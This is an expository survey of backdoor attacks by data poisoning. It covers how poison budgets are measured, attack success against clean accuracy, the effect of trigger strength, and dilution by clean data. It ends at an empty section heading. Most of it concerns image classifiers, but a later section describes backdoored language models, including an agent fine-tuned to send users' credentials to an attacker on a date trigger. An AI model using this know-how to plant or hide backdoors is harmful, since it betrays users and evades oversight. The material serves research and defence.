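# Poisoning sample budgets and the trade-off between backdoor success and clean accuracy

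## What a poisoning budget is and how a backdoor is measured

In a backdoor attack by data poisoning, the attacker alters a small part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input carries a particular mark. Researchers call the mark the *trigger* and the hidden behaviour the *backdoor*. The *poisoning budget* is the amount of data the attacker alters. Much of the research concerns images, and the two quantities that matter most in it are how often the trigger works for a given budget and how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary inputs.

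An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. In supervised learning, the developer starts with a training set of labelled pictures and adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The model's accuracy is the fraction of right answers it gives on a separate test set. CIFAR-10, a common practice dataset, has 50,000 small training photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes, and 10,000 test photographs. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports accuracies between 92% and 97% on CIFAR-10 for four common model designs trained without poison.

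Standard classifier training does not check whether labels are correct. To plant a backdoor, the attacker chooses a *target class*, such as "bird", and a trigger, such as a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of the picture. The attacker then adds the trigger to some training images and makes sure they are labelled "bird". The victim unknowingly trains a classifier on the whole collection, including the poisoned images. Because the pattern appears with the label "bird" in every poisoned image, the model learns to treat it as evidence of a bird. When the attacker later adds the pattern to a picture of a truck (the *source class*), the model classifies it as a bird. The model still recognises the truck without the pattern, so testing it on ordinary pictures does not reveal the backdoor.

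An attacker can pair the trigger with the target label in two ways. In a *dirty-label* attack, the attacker takes images from other classes and changes their labels to the target class. A *clean-label* attack uses images from the target class itself, so the labels stay correct. Dirty-label poison is effective but easy to spot. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) trained a filter on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a CIFAR-10 training set by how badly each label fitted its image. The set of 50,000 images included 100 poisoned ones, and about 20 of those ranked among the 300 most suspicious, where a person checking them would immediately see that they were mislabeled.

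Clean-label poison gets past a human inspector because the images are correctly labelled, but the model can learn to recognise a bird from its ordinary features, so it is less likely to learn the trigger. When Tsipras and colleagues added the trigger to correctly labelled images without changing them further, the attack failed. With 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the class, the trigger worked on more than half of the test images for only one of the ten possible target classes. After they distorted the poisoned images slightly to make them harder to recognise, 75 were enough to reach that success rate for five of the ten classes.

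The *threat model* specifies how much the attacker can do besides altering data. Unless marked otherwise, the threat model here is the one Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, where the attacker can modify a dataset before releasing it and only the victim controls training. Attackers within this model differ in what they know. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has no information beyond the dataset, while Tsipras and colleagues mostly assume one who knows the model design and the training procedure. Wu and colleagues put attacks in which the attacker also runs the training into a separate category. Budgets from that category are a poor guide to what poisoned data alone can do, because the attacker can tune the training until the backdoor works.

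### Three ways to count the poison

The simplest measure of a budget is the *poison count* $P$, the absolute number of poisoned training images. The *poisoning rate* divides that count by the size of the whole training set, $N$. The *target-class share* divides it by $N_t$, the number of training images that carry the target label once the poison is in place:

$$\text{poisoning rate}=\frac{P}{N},\qquad \text{target-class share}=\frac{P}{N_t}.$$

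The rate and the share can differ by a factor of ten or more, and the share also depends on how the poison enters the dataset.

| How the 500 images enter | Training images in all | Images with the target label | Clean ones among them | Poisoning rate | Target-class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, relabelled in place | 50,000 | 5,500 | 5,000 | 1% | 9.1% |
| Dirty-label, added as extra copies | 50,500 | 5,500 | 5,000 | 0.99% | 9.1% |
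| Dirty-label, swapped for target-class images | 50,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 1% | 10% |
| Clean-label | 50,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 1% | 10% |

The gap widens with more classes. CIFAR-100 splits the same number of training images into 100 classes of 500. A 1% rate is again 500 images, but in a dirty-label attack they make up half of the images labelled as the target class, and in a clean-label attack they are the entire class. Wu and colleagues tested rates from 0.1% to 10% on four datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. A dirty-label attack at the 10% rate there gives the target class 10,000 poisoned images and 500 clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the same rate gives it 5,000 of each, so 10% poisoning describes quite different situations on the two datasets.

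The terms used in the literature make this worse. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses "poison-rate" for the poisoned share of the target class and "effective-poisoning-rate" for the poisoned share of the whole training set. Its poisoned images replace clean images of the target class (the third row of the table), which keeps every class at its original size and removes one possible cause of a change in accuracy. One of its datasets has five kinds of flowers in classes of 675 to 980 images, an *imbalance ratio* (largest class divided by smallest) of about 1.5. Poisoning 10% of the target class in that dataset means 67 poisoned images (1.7% of the training set) if the target is the sunflower and 98 (2.5%) if it is the dandelion.

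Zhu and colleagues use a default rate of 10% for all their attacks, but for clean-label attacks this is 10% of the target class, not of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, that means 500 images for clean-label attacks and 5,000 for the others. Papers also differ on the denominator of the ordinary rate. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of trigger characteristics, divides by the size of the original training set, whereas *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on a defence, divides by the total of clean and poisoned images. The choice hardly matters for an attacker who adds 500 images to 50,000, but for one who adds 25,000, the rate is 50% by the first method and 33% by the second. The poison count is unambiguous, but on its own it doesn't show how much clean data there is.

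### Measuring the backdoor and the damage

The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the fraction of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Write $f$ for the trained model, $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target class. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(f)=\frac{\text{number of test images with } y\neq t \text{ and } f(T(x))=t}{\text{number of test images with } y\neq t}.$$

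*Clean accuracy*, which some papers call benign accuracy, is the ordinary kind, on test images without the trigger:

$$\mathrm{CA}(f)=\frac{\text{number of test images with } f(x)=y}{\text{number of test images}}.$$

The first formula includes the condition $y\neq t$ because labeling a bird "bird" is not a success for an attacker whose target class is "bird". Truong and colleagues explain that the aim is to gauge the ability to *change* a prediction. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 of the 10,000 test images belong to the target class. A model with 93% accuracy and no backdoor would label about 930 of them correctly, with or without the trigger, and if these counted, the attack would appear to succeed 9.3% of the time. With hundreds of classes, this error is close to zero. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) omits the condition and defines ASR as the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the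 target label. The omission makes little difference for ASRs near 100%, but at small budgets, where a backdoor only begins to form, it can make a weak attack look effective.

Leaving out the target class still leaves some false successes. An unpoisoned model sometimes mistakes a plane for a bird, and a trigger can cause further mistakes by covering part of the picture. The control for these mistakes is a second model $f_0$, trained in the same way on the same data without poison. Its score on the triggered images, $\mathrm{ASR}(f_0)$, is the *baseline ASR*, and only success above that level is evidence of a backdoor.

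A trigger can lower accuracy considerably even when the model has not been poisoned. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, pasted a yellow square onto traffic signs and tested a detector that had not seen the square in training. Its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 72.6%. The poisoned detector's accuracy on signs with the square was only 1.3%, so the backdoor was real, but eight points of the fall came from the square itself rather than the poisoning.

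The same control is the reference for clean accuracy, where the drop due to the attack is $\mathrm{CA}(f_0)-\mathrm{CA}(f)$. Zhu and colleagues, for example, report a clean accuracy of 91.19% for an unpoisoned network on CIFAR-10 and 90.46% for the same design under a dirty-label attack with an ASR of 99.93%. The second figure doesn't look low until it is compared with the first, which suggests that the attack may have reduced accuracy. They report no ASR for unpoisoned networks, a common omission that is harmless when attacks nearly always succeed.

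*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) corrects for ordinary mistakes in another way, by computing ASR only on images that the poisoned model classifies correctly without the trigger. This excludes a plane that the model would have called a bird anyway, but still includes images that the model gets wrong only because the trigger spoils the picture. Each model is also tested on its own selection of images, so two models' scores are not strictly comparable.

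One trained model is also too few to measure a backdoor reliably. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the images in random order, and the attacker usually picks the images to poison at random. A *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, so a new seed gives a somewhat different model from the same budget. Wu and colleagues note that ASR often fluctuates widely when researchers repeat an attack with a new random choice of images. In one experiment, Truong and colleagues trained ten models for each combination of target class and training method, with new poisoned images each time. Abad and colleagues repeated every experiment five times, for a total of 11,120 backdoored models.

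Repeating experiments matters even more for clean accuracy, because the effects there are so small. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) lists the change in accuracy beside the ASR, and one simple classifier of handwritten digits was 0.05 percentage points more accurate with 5% of its training data poisoned. Poisoning is unlikely to have caused that gain, and a loss of the same size would be equally weak evidence of harm.

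### The experiments of 2017

Two papers from 2017 began this line of work, but only one fits the data-only threat model. *BadNets* does not, because its victim outsources training to the attacker. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set, but they sometimes also changed the training settings to get the model to converge.

Their first experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which the unpoisoned network was 99.5% accurate. They tried a single bright pixel and a small pattern as triggers, and ran all 90 pairings of a source digit with a target digit, as well as an attack in which the trigger turned every digit into the next one. Across the 90 pairings, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 points higher than the unpoisoned network's and in some cases 0.05 points lower, while the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images. On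 traffic signs, they used three different stickers as triggers, and the poisoned detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Average clean accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the unpoisoned detector. But with the bomb-shaped sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Gu and colleagues studied the budget only briefly. They varied the poisoned fraction on MNIST and found that increasing it raised the error on clean images and lowered the error on triggered ones, and that 10% was enough for the attack to work. Two years later, Tsipras and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with standard training and planted a working backdoor with a far smaller fraction, 0.15% of the training set, or about 75 images.

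The other paper, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), focused on the number of poisoned images. It assumed an attacker who can add a few images to the training data but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. The experiments used face recognition, with around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They varied the number of poisoned images from 5 to 1,154, along with the trigger's pattern, size and how faintly it blended into the picture. With a pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned images gave an ASR of about 90% or more, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of roughly 50 samples. When the attacker wanted the model to misidentify only one photograph and slightly noisy versions of it, five poisoned images were enough in all ten repetitions.

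These counts depend on the trigger. When Chen and colleagues blended black-framed glasses faintly into the training images instead of the purple sunglasses, 57 images produced an ASR of 7.25%, and they needed about ten times as many to match the sunglasses. Their scoring was stricter than usual, since a prediction counted only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85. They also tested the poisoned models with the *wrong* glasses or pattern, a control that later work often omits. The success rate was 0%, so the models had learned to respond to the specific trigger rather than to eyewear in general.

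The 57 poisoned images are about 0.01% of the dataset, which makes the attack look more impressive than their share of the target class does. The dataset averages fewer than 500 images per person, so 57 additions would be roughly a tenth of the images under a typical target's name. The target-class share is the more relevant figure here because Chen and colleagues balanced their unequal classes by drawing 90 images per person in each pass through the data. How often a poisoned image came up in training therefore depended on how many other images had the same name, and hardly at all on the images of the other 1,282 people.

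### What would count as a trade-off

*BadNets* reports the earliest version of the trade-off between backdoor success and clean accuracy, in which more poison makes the trigger work more often and lowers accuracy on clean images. By the measures above, two budgets show a trade-off if the larger one gives a higher ASR *and* a lower clean accuracy, with both differences bigger than the spread between seeds. There is no trade-off if only one of the two changes, because the extra poison then either strengthens the attack without lowering clean accuracy or lowers clean accuracy without strengthening the attack.

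Results from Chen and colleagues show why both conditions are needed. In one series they blended a cartoon image very faintly into the training pictures and somewhat more strongly into the test pictures. Their unpoisoned model had a clean accuracy of 97.83%.

| Poison count | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 83.00% | 97.26% |
| 230 | 91.79% | 97.19% |
| 577 | 99.89% | 97.13% |
| 1,154 | 99.92% | 95.59% |

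ASR rises and clean accuracy falls from the first row to the last, as in a trade-off, but the large changes happen at different steps. Between 115 and 577 images, ASR rose by almost 17 points while clean accuracy fell by 0.13 points, less than the 0.35-point range that the same researchers saw across ten repetitions of their single-photograph attack. Between 577 and 1,154 images, clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points and ASR barely rose. That loss may be specific to this setting, because clean accuracy at 1,154 images stayed between 96.91% and 97.72% with the three other combinations of pattern and blending strength in the same experiment.

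## How backdoor success depends on the number and share of poisoned images

The poison counts in that series from Chen and colleagues lie near the top of the curve of ASR against poison count. When only the poison count changes, ASR usually starts near its baseline, climbs steeply over a fairly narrow range of counts and then levels off close to 100%. Attacks differ mostly in the count at which ASR begins to climb. For some triggers a single poisoned image is enough, while for others a few hundred make no visible difference.

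### The shape of the curve

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of poisoned images on IN-100, a set of 129,395 large photographs in 100 classes from ImageNet. In their clean-label attack, 460 poisoned images gave an ASR of 59.23%, and 520 gave 83.76%. The 13% larger budget raised ASR by more than 24 points. The unpoisoned network had an ASR of 0.01%, so practically all of this success came from the poison.

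In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested the clean-label attack of Tsipras and colleagues at nine poison counts. Success stayed between 2% and 10% from 5 poisoned images up to 200, then rose to 30% at 300, 68% at 400 and 92% at 500. They enlarged the training set along with the number of poisoned images, so the results don't isolate the effect of the count, but the long flat start and sudden rise are typical.

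Backdoor success plausibly rises steeply once there are enough poisoned images for the network to learn the trigger. A network can memorise one or two mislabelled images as exceptions, or ignore the trigger if the images are correctly labelled. Each further poisoned image repeats the same pattern with the same label, and at some point responding to the pattern lowers the training error more easily than handling the images one by one. Zhu and colleagues argue that a few neurons are enough to link a shared trigger to a label, whereas ordinary images require complex and varied features. Once the link works on nearly every image, more poison can raise the success rate only slightly.

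$P_{90}$, the smallest poison count that gives an ASR of at least 90%, is a convenient summary of the curve. It was about 57 for the purple sunglasses of Chen and colleagues. $P_{90}$ is hard to estimate from a single budget unless that budget happens to be near it. An attack that fails with 200 images may work with 500, and one that reaches 99.9% with 5,000 may have needed only 50. Averages are also hard to interpret on the steep part of the curve. Yang and colleagues report means over five training runs, and a mean of 59% could come from five half-working backdoors or from three good ones and two failures.

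### Patterns, networks and labels

The pattern of the trigger can move the whole curve. Because a clean-label trigger has to compete with the ordinary contents of the picture, Yang and colleagues looked for a faint pattern that would stand out as much as possible from the normal variation among photographs. They measured how far a pattern stands out by

$$\text{separation}=\frac{\alpha^{2}}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

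Here $\delta$ is the pattern, with a number between −1 and 1 for every pixel value, and $\alpha$ is its strength, the maximum change to any pixel value. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how pixel values vary together across natural images, and its inverse gives the greatest weight to changes that are rare in photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Under a simple model of that smoothness, the highest-scoring pattern that is the same in all three colour channels is a checkerboard of one-pixel squares. The formula measures only how unusual a pattern is, so experiments are needed to determine whether a network learns it.

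On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 images, or 0.04% of the training set, using a trigger with a strength of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The attack success rate (ASR) was 95.72%, against a baseline of 5.20%. When they changed only the trigger pattern, the ASR was 0.64% for random noise, 33.93% for a checkerboard with squares two pixels wide, 58.44% for horizontal stripes and 84.01% for vertical stripes. The success of the attack therefore depended on the trigger pattern as well as the number of poisoned images.

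Even one poisoned image, 0.002% of the training set, gave the single-pixel checkerboard an ASR of 74.41%. Repeated exposure may partly explain this, since a classifier usually goes through its training set many times and the image appears in every pass. The curve can also flatten quickly. The first image added about 69 points to the baseline, and the next nineteen added 21.

Yang and colleagues ran nine earlier clean-label attacks with the same 20 images. Five had an ASR below 1%, including the attack of Tsipras and colleagues (0.57%) and SIG (0.36%), which overlays a faint wave pattern. The best of the nine was BAAT, which edits recognisable attributes of the picture and reached 34.99%. These figures do not show that the older attacks fail in general, because Yang and colleagues chose budgets at which their own trigger works. At 20 images, most of the others are still in the range where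 a few more images would barely raise the ASR. On IN-100, with 520 images, BAAT beat the checkerboard with an ASR of 93.40%, though it also altered the pictures far more. Two of the earlier attacks scored 6% and 7% on CIFAR-10, but the 5.20% baseline applies only to the checkerboard, and without baselines for their own triggers it is impossible to tell whether they planted a backdoor.

The ASR also depends on the victim's network. With 20 poisoned images, it was between 89% and 99% for four convolutional networks, the standard type for small photographs. It was only 50.23% and 35.77% for two transformers, a newer type that divides the picture into patches. With 100 poisoned images, the transformers' ASRs rose to 76.06% and 53.58%. $P_{90}$ is therefore above 100 for both transformers, but at most 20 for three of the four convolutional networks. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers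 trained from scratch need more data than CIFAR-10 provides to learn both the ordinary task and the trigger. The transformers were also less accurate on clean images, which fits that explanation.

The other large influence is how the labels relate to the images. Clean-label attacks generally need more poison than dirty-label ones, but an older experiment shows that the label's relation to the image the network receives is what matters. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, exploited the way training software shrinks large photographs to a standard size. They prepared photographs of the target person that, when shrunk, turned into images of somebody else wearing the trigger. The network therefore trained on mislabelled faces, even though every label would look correct to a person checking the full-size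 files.

The attack therefore needed about as many poisoned images as a dirty-label attack. Wang and colleagues used 4,921 photographs of 60 people and a network already trained on ImageNet. With 59 poisoned images, one for each of the other people, the ASR was 100%, the same as for an undisguised dirty-label attack. With 30 images, a poisoning rate of 0.61%, it was 95.4%, though 30 images equal a third of the target person's 90 photographs. As a simple defence, Wang and colleagues recommend shrinking each picture in two steps, with a random size in between, which destroys the hidden image. Checking labels on the shrunken pictures would also expose it.

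A small number of poisoned images can be hard to find by searching the training set. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, PoisonSpot, a detector built for clean-label backdoors, caught only one of the 20 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 73.84% of the clean ones. Yang and colleagues had more success with strongly blurring the images given to the trained network, which cut the ASR from about 96% to near zero. When they switched to a coarser checkerboard to get around the blur, they also raised the number of poisoned images from 20 to 100, but the ASR was still only 51% to 71%. A defence can therefore be useful even when an attacker can adapt to it, if adapting takes several times as much poison.

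### Stronger triggers in place of more images

A larger or more visible trigger can partly substitute for more poisoned images. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the size of the trigger patch in two clean-label attacks. With 500 poisoned images, the success of Tsipras and colleagues' attack rose from 86% with a patch three pixels wide to 97% with five and 100% with eight. The *hidden trigger* attack alters training images, without a visible patch, so that the network's internal features for them resemble those of triggered images. With 800 poisoned images, its success was 20%, 33% and 69% for the same three patch sizes.

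The most systematic evidence on trigger strength comes from Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who varied the trigger's opacity in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*. They used a small square as the trigger in a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, with a default poisoning rate of 5%, or 2,500 images. At an opacity of 0.3, the ASR was 11.75%, barely above the 10% they treat as random guessing. It rose to 67.66% at 0.4, 95.07% at 0.5 and 99.65% for a fully opaque square. As with the number of poisoned images, the ASR stays flat at first, then rises steeply and levels off as trigger strength increases.

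Lin and colleagues also repeated the training at higher poisoning rates. At 30%, or 15,000 images, a trigger with an opacity of 0.3 achieved an ASR above 90%, although it had barely worked with 2,500 images. The attacker could therefore lower the opacity by 0.2, but would have to poison 12,500 more images. At the 30% rate, poisoned images would also make up most of those labelled as the target class.

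No fixed number of poisoned images is equivalent to a given increase in trigger strength, because the trade-off depends on where an attack sits on its curve. When Yang and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 budget by 95%, from 20 images to one, ASR fell by 21 points. Cutting the strength by 60%, from 10 to 4, lowered it by 58 points. ASR was much more sensitive to the number of images on IN-100, where using 12% fewer lowered it by 24 points and reducing the strength by a quarter, from 16 to 12, lowered it by 33. A budget reported without the trigger's strength is therefore incomplete.

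Attackers can also use different trigger strengths in training and testing, which complicates the measurement of ASR. Networks trained on a faint trigger usually respond to a stronger version of it. Lin and colleagues trained a network at an opacity of 0.4 and measured an ASR of 67.66% at that opacity and 96.54% with an opaque square. Yang and colleagues trained a network with 20 checkerboard images at a strength of 4. Its ASR was 37.47% at that strength and 95.92% at a strength of 10, as high as if the training images had carried the stronger trigger. With one poisoned image, testing at a strength of 15 instead of 10 raised the ASR from 74.41% to 95.87%.

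The same trained network can show a moderate or near-maximum attack success rate (ASR), depending on the strength of the trigger at test time. A moderate ASR at the strength used in training does not show that the backdoor is weak, so a defender who finds a faint pattern in a dataset should also test the network with stronger versions of it.

The attack is less successful when the trigger is fainter at test time than in training. Networks trained on an opaque square had an ASR of 91.62% at a test opacity of 0.7, but at the faintest test setting, networks trained with a single opacity had an ASR of only about 10%. Lin and colleagues avoided this drop by mixing opacities. Keeping the poisoning rate at 10%, they gave half of the poisoned images a very faint square and the other half a clearly visible one. With the best mixture, the lowest ASR across all test opacities was 92.77%, against 10.61%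 for the best network trained on one opacity with the same number and share of poisoned images.

### Holding the percentage fixed

Pattern, strength, labels and network all affect the success curve, but they don't determine whether success depends on the number of poisoned images, the poisoning rate or the target-class share. These three quantities rise and fall together within one dataset, so experiments at a single dataset size cannot show which one matters. Across datasets of different sizes, an attack at a 1% poisoning rate would do equally well if only the rate mattered, but better in the larger dataset if only the number mattered, because that dataset would contain more poisoned images.

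Schwarzschild and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, starting with 5 poisoned images among 500 and increasing both numbers in proportion, up to 500 among 50,000. Besides the two backdoor attacks, they tested two attacks that have no trigger and aim to make the network misclassify one particular test image. *Feature collision* gives the poisoned images internal features close to those of the test image, and *convex polytope* surrounds the test image's features with those of several poisoned images. They measured success as the share of trials in which the attack worked, drawing new images and classes for each trial. The standard errors are about 4 to 7 percentage points.

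| Poisoned / all training images | Clean-label backdoor (Tsipras and colleagues) | Hidden trigger backdoor | Feature collision (no trigger) | Convex polytope (no trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 6% | 26% | 46% | 100% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 10% | 50% | 63% | 88% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 4% | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 30% | 59% | 72% | 55% |
| 400 / 40,000 | 68% | 62% | 80% | 43% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 92% | 53% | 78% | 26% |

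Every row has a poisoning rate of 1%. All four attacks draw their poison from a single class, so the poison was also a constant 10% of that class if the ten classes stayed equal in size. Yet success ran from 6% to 92% for one attack and from 100% to 26% for another. Convex polytope looks by far the most dangerous of the four at 500 training images but is the weakest at 50,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that matching the percentage alone is not enough to compare attacks tested on datasets of different sizes. Their argument also applies to the target-class share.

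The table is weaker evidence that the count is the right measure. Both backdoor attacks improved as the count rose, and the attack whose success fell has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. But other things also changed as the dataset grew. The network attacked with the clean-label backdoor was trained from scratch, and 500 images are too few for that. Even with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, networks trained from scratch were only 60% to 69% accurate. Larger datasets also mean longer training. If every dataset was used for 100 passes in batches of 128 images, as the full one was, the network was updated about 400 times on 500 images and about 39,000 times on 50,000. Some of the rise from 6% to 92% may be due to better and longer training rather than to the extra poison.

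Training length also bears on what "depends on the count" can mean. Suppose training makes $E$ passes through a dataset of $N$ images, $P$ of them poisoned. The network then processes a poisoned image $E\times P$ times, no matter how much clean data there is. If the developer instead fixes the number of updates at $S$, with $b$ images in each batch, the expected number is

$$S\times b\times\frac{P}{N},$$

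which falls as clean data grow. In the first case the network's exposure to the trigger follows the count, and in the second it follows the poisoning rate. Most image experiments fix the number of passes, which by itself favours the count.

### Holding the count fixed

A more direct test would keep the same poisoned images and add only clean ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not run this test, but two of their series share a setup and together allow the comparison. Both used a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10 images, some of them poisoned. One series kept the dataset at 2,500 images and increased the number poisoned, while the other kept the poisoned share at 1% and increased the size of the dataset.

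| Poisoned images | Training images | Clean-label backdoor (Tsipras and colleagues) | Hidden trigger backdoor | Feature collision (no trigger) | Convex polytope (no trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 5% | 7% | 23% | 24% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2% | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 2% | 2% | 59% | 38% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3% | 2% | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 1% | 10% | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 1% | 3% | 14% | 2% |

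The amount of clean data greatly affected the success of the two attacks without a trigger. With 100 poisoned images, the success of feature collision fell from 59% to 23% when the dataset grew from 2,500 images to 10,000. The last pair of rows shows a more extreme difference, partly because the smaller dataset had only 250 images per class, so there were as many poisoned images as images in a whole class. For these attacks, the number of poisoned images alone is no better a predictor of success than the percentage.

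The two backdoor columns cannot show whether clean data dilutes a backdoor's success, because both attacks failed, with success rates of 10% or below in every row.

A backdoor may withstand dilution better than an attack without a trigger. An attack without a trigger has to change how the network classifies one ordinary image, and training on similar clean images counteracts that change. Clean images never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does not directly counteract the link between the trigger and the target class. They can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, for example by helping the network learn better ordinary features.

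Comparisons between datasets weakly support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues needed about 57 poisoned images among some 600,000 photographs of faces, and Wang and colleagues needed 30 among 4,921. The poisoning rates differ by a factor of about 60, but the counts differ by a factor of only about two. However, the triggers and networks were also different, and the class balancing that Chen and colleagues used kept most of the other data from diluting their poison.

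Yang and colleagues used one pattern on four datasets, with strengths of 16 on IN-100 and 10 elsewhere:

| Dataset | Training images | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Target-class share | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-8 (faces, 8 classes) | 162,770 | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.39% |
| IN-100 | 129,395 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.76% |

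The first two rows have the same poison count, but CelebA-8 has three times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and nine times as many in the target class. The attack did slightly better on CelebA-8, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the poisoned share determines success. The pictures also differ, however, so this doesn't prove that clean data are irrelevant. Yang and colleagues suspect that the smooth backgrounds of aligned face photographs make a checkerboard easy to learn. On IN-100, whose photographs are large and richly textured, the attack had the biggest budget by all three measures but the lowest ASR. Across these four datasets, the kind of picture evidently matters more than the size of the poison budget, whichever measure is used.

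Share also limits who can plant a backdoor, regardless of whether it affects how well the backdoor works. A clean-label attacker can poison only as many images as the target class contains. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14, depending on the class. Someone who controlled one such website could easily exceed the 0.4% share that was enough on CIFAR-10, but would fall far short of the 40% in the IN-100 experiment.

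### Evidence from language models

Researchers have separated the effect of the number of poisoned samples from that of their share much more thoroughly for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They trained 72 models, three for each of 24 configurations, and measured how much less predictable a model's text became after the trigger.

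The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In the main series, larger models also trained on more clean data, so they may learn from fewer examples, which would have offset the dilution. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the poison remained about equally effective.

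The same pattern held when a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success still depended on the number of poisoned examples as the number of ordinary examples ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. However, each poisoned example had a clean counterpart in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger, so the clean examples most closely related to the backdoor always matched the poisoned ones in number. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text alone slowly weakened an existing backdoor.

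In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the number and share of poisoned examples independently for a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. If the system date was in 2026, the backdoored model added a command that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, and so has more control than the data-only threat model allows, but this experiment used ordinary fine-tuning. Across 161 training runs, they used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones.

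No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, regardless of how few benign examples it used. Even 750 poisoned examples that made up 49% of the data were not enough, but runs with about 1,000 or more often succeeded. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the runs by poisoned fraction, they saw no steady trend. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the seed. Four runs with identical budgets had almost the same training error but ASRs from 23% to 99.7%. Averaging those runs would suggest a moderately effective backdoor and hide the variation.

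The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Among the successful runs in which poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 models issued the malicious command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did. The models seem to have needed enough benign examples to learn to issue the command only when the trigger was present.

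The language-model results give reason to report the poison count for image classifiers and to be wary of treating a large clean dataset as protection, but the specific numbers do not carry over. The checkerboard needed at most 20 images for an ASR of 90% on CIFAR-10, the clean-label attack that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested needed between 400 and 500, and the two language-model thresholds differ by a factor of three or more. These image experiments also have not shown that a working backdoor is unaffected by added clean data. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues varied the amount of poison within a dataset, Lin and colleagues varied the rate and the opacity, and the fixed-count comparison from Schwarzschild and colleagues applies only to attacks without a trigger.

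Some differences between language models and image classifiers could change the answer. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the model processed each example once, whereas an image classifier typically processes each picture a hundred times or more. A classifier also has a fixed list of classes, which models that generate text do not. Each clean picture of a bird, unlike one of a truck, trains the classifier to predict the label "bird" from ordinary features, which could make the trigger unnecessary.

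An experiment on images could test this by fixing the trigger, the poison count and the number of passes at values that give an ASR of around 50%, and then adding clean images either to the target class or to the other classes. If only the poison count matters, ASR should stay the same in both cases. If the poisoned share of the target class matters, ASR should fall only when the clean images are added to that class. If the overall poisoning rate matters, ASR should fall equally in both cases.

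## What poisoning costs in clean accuracy

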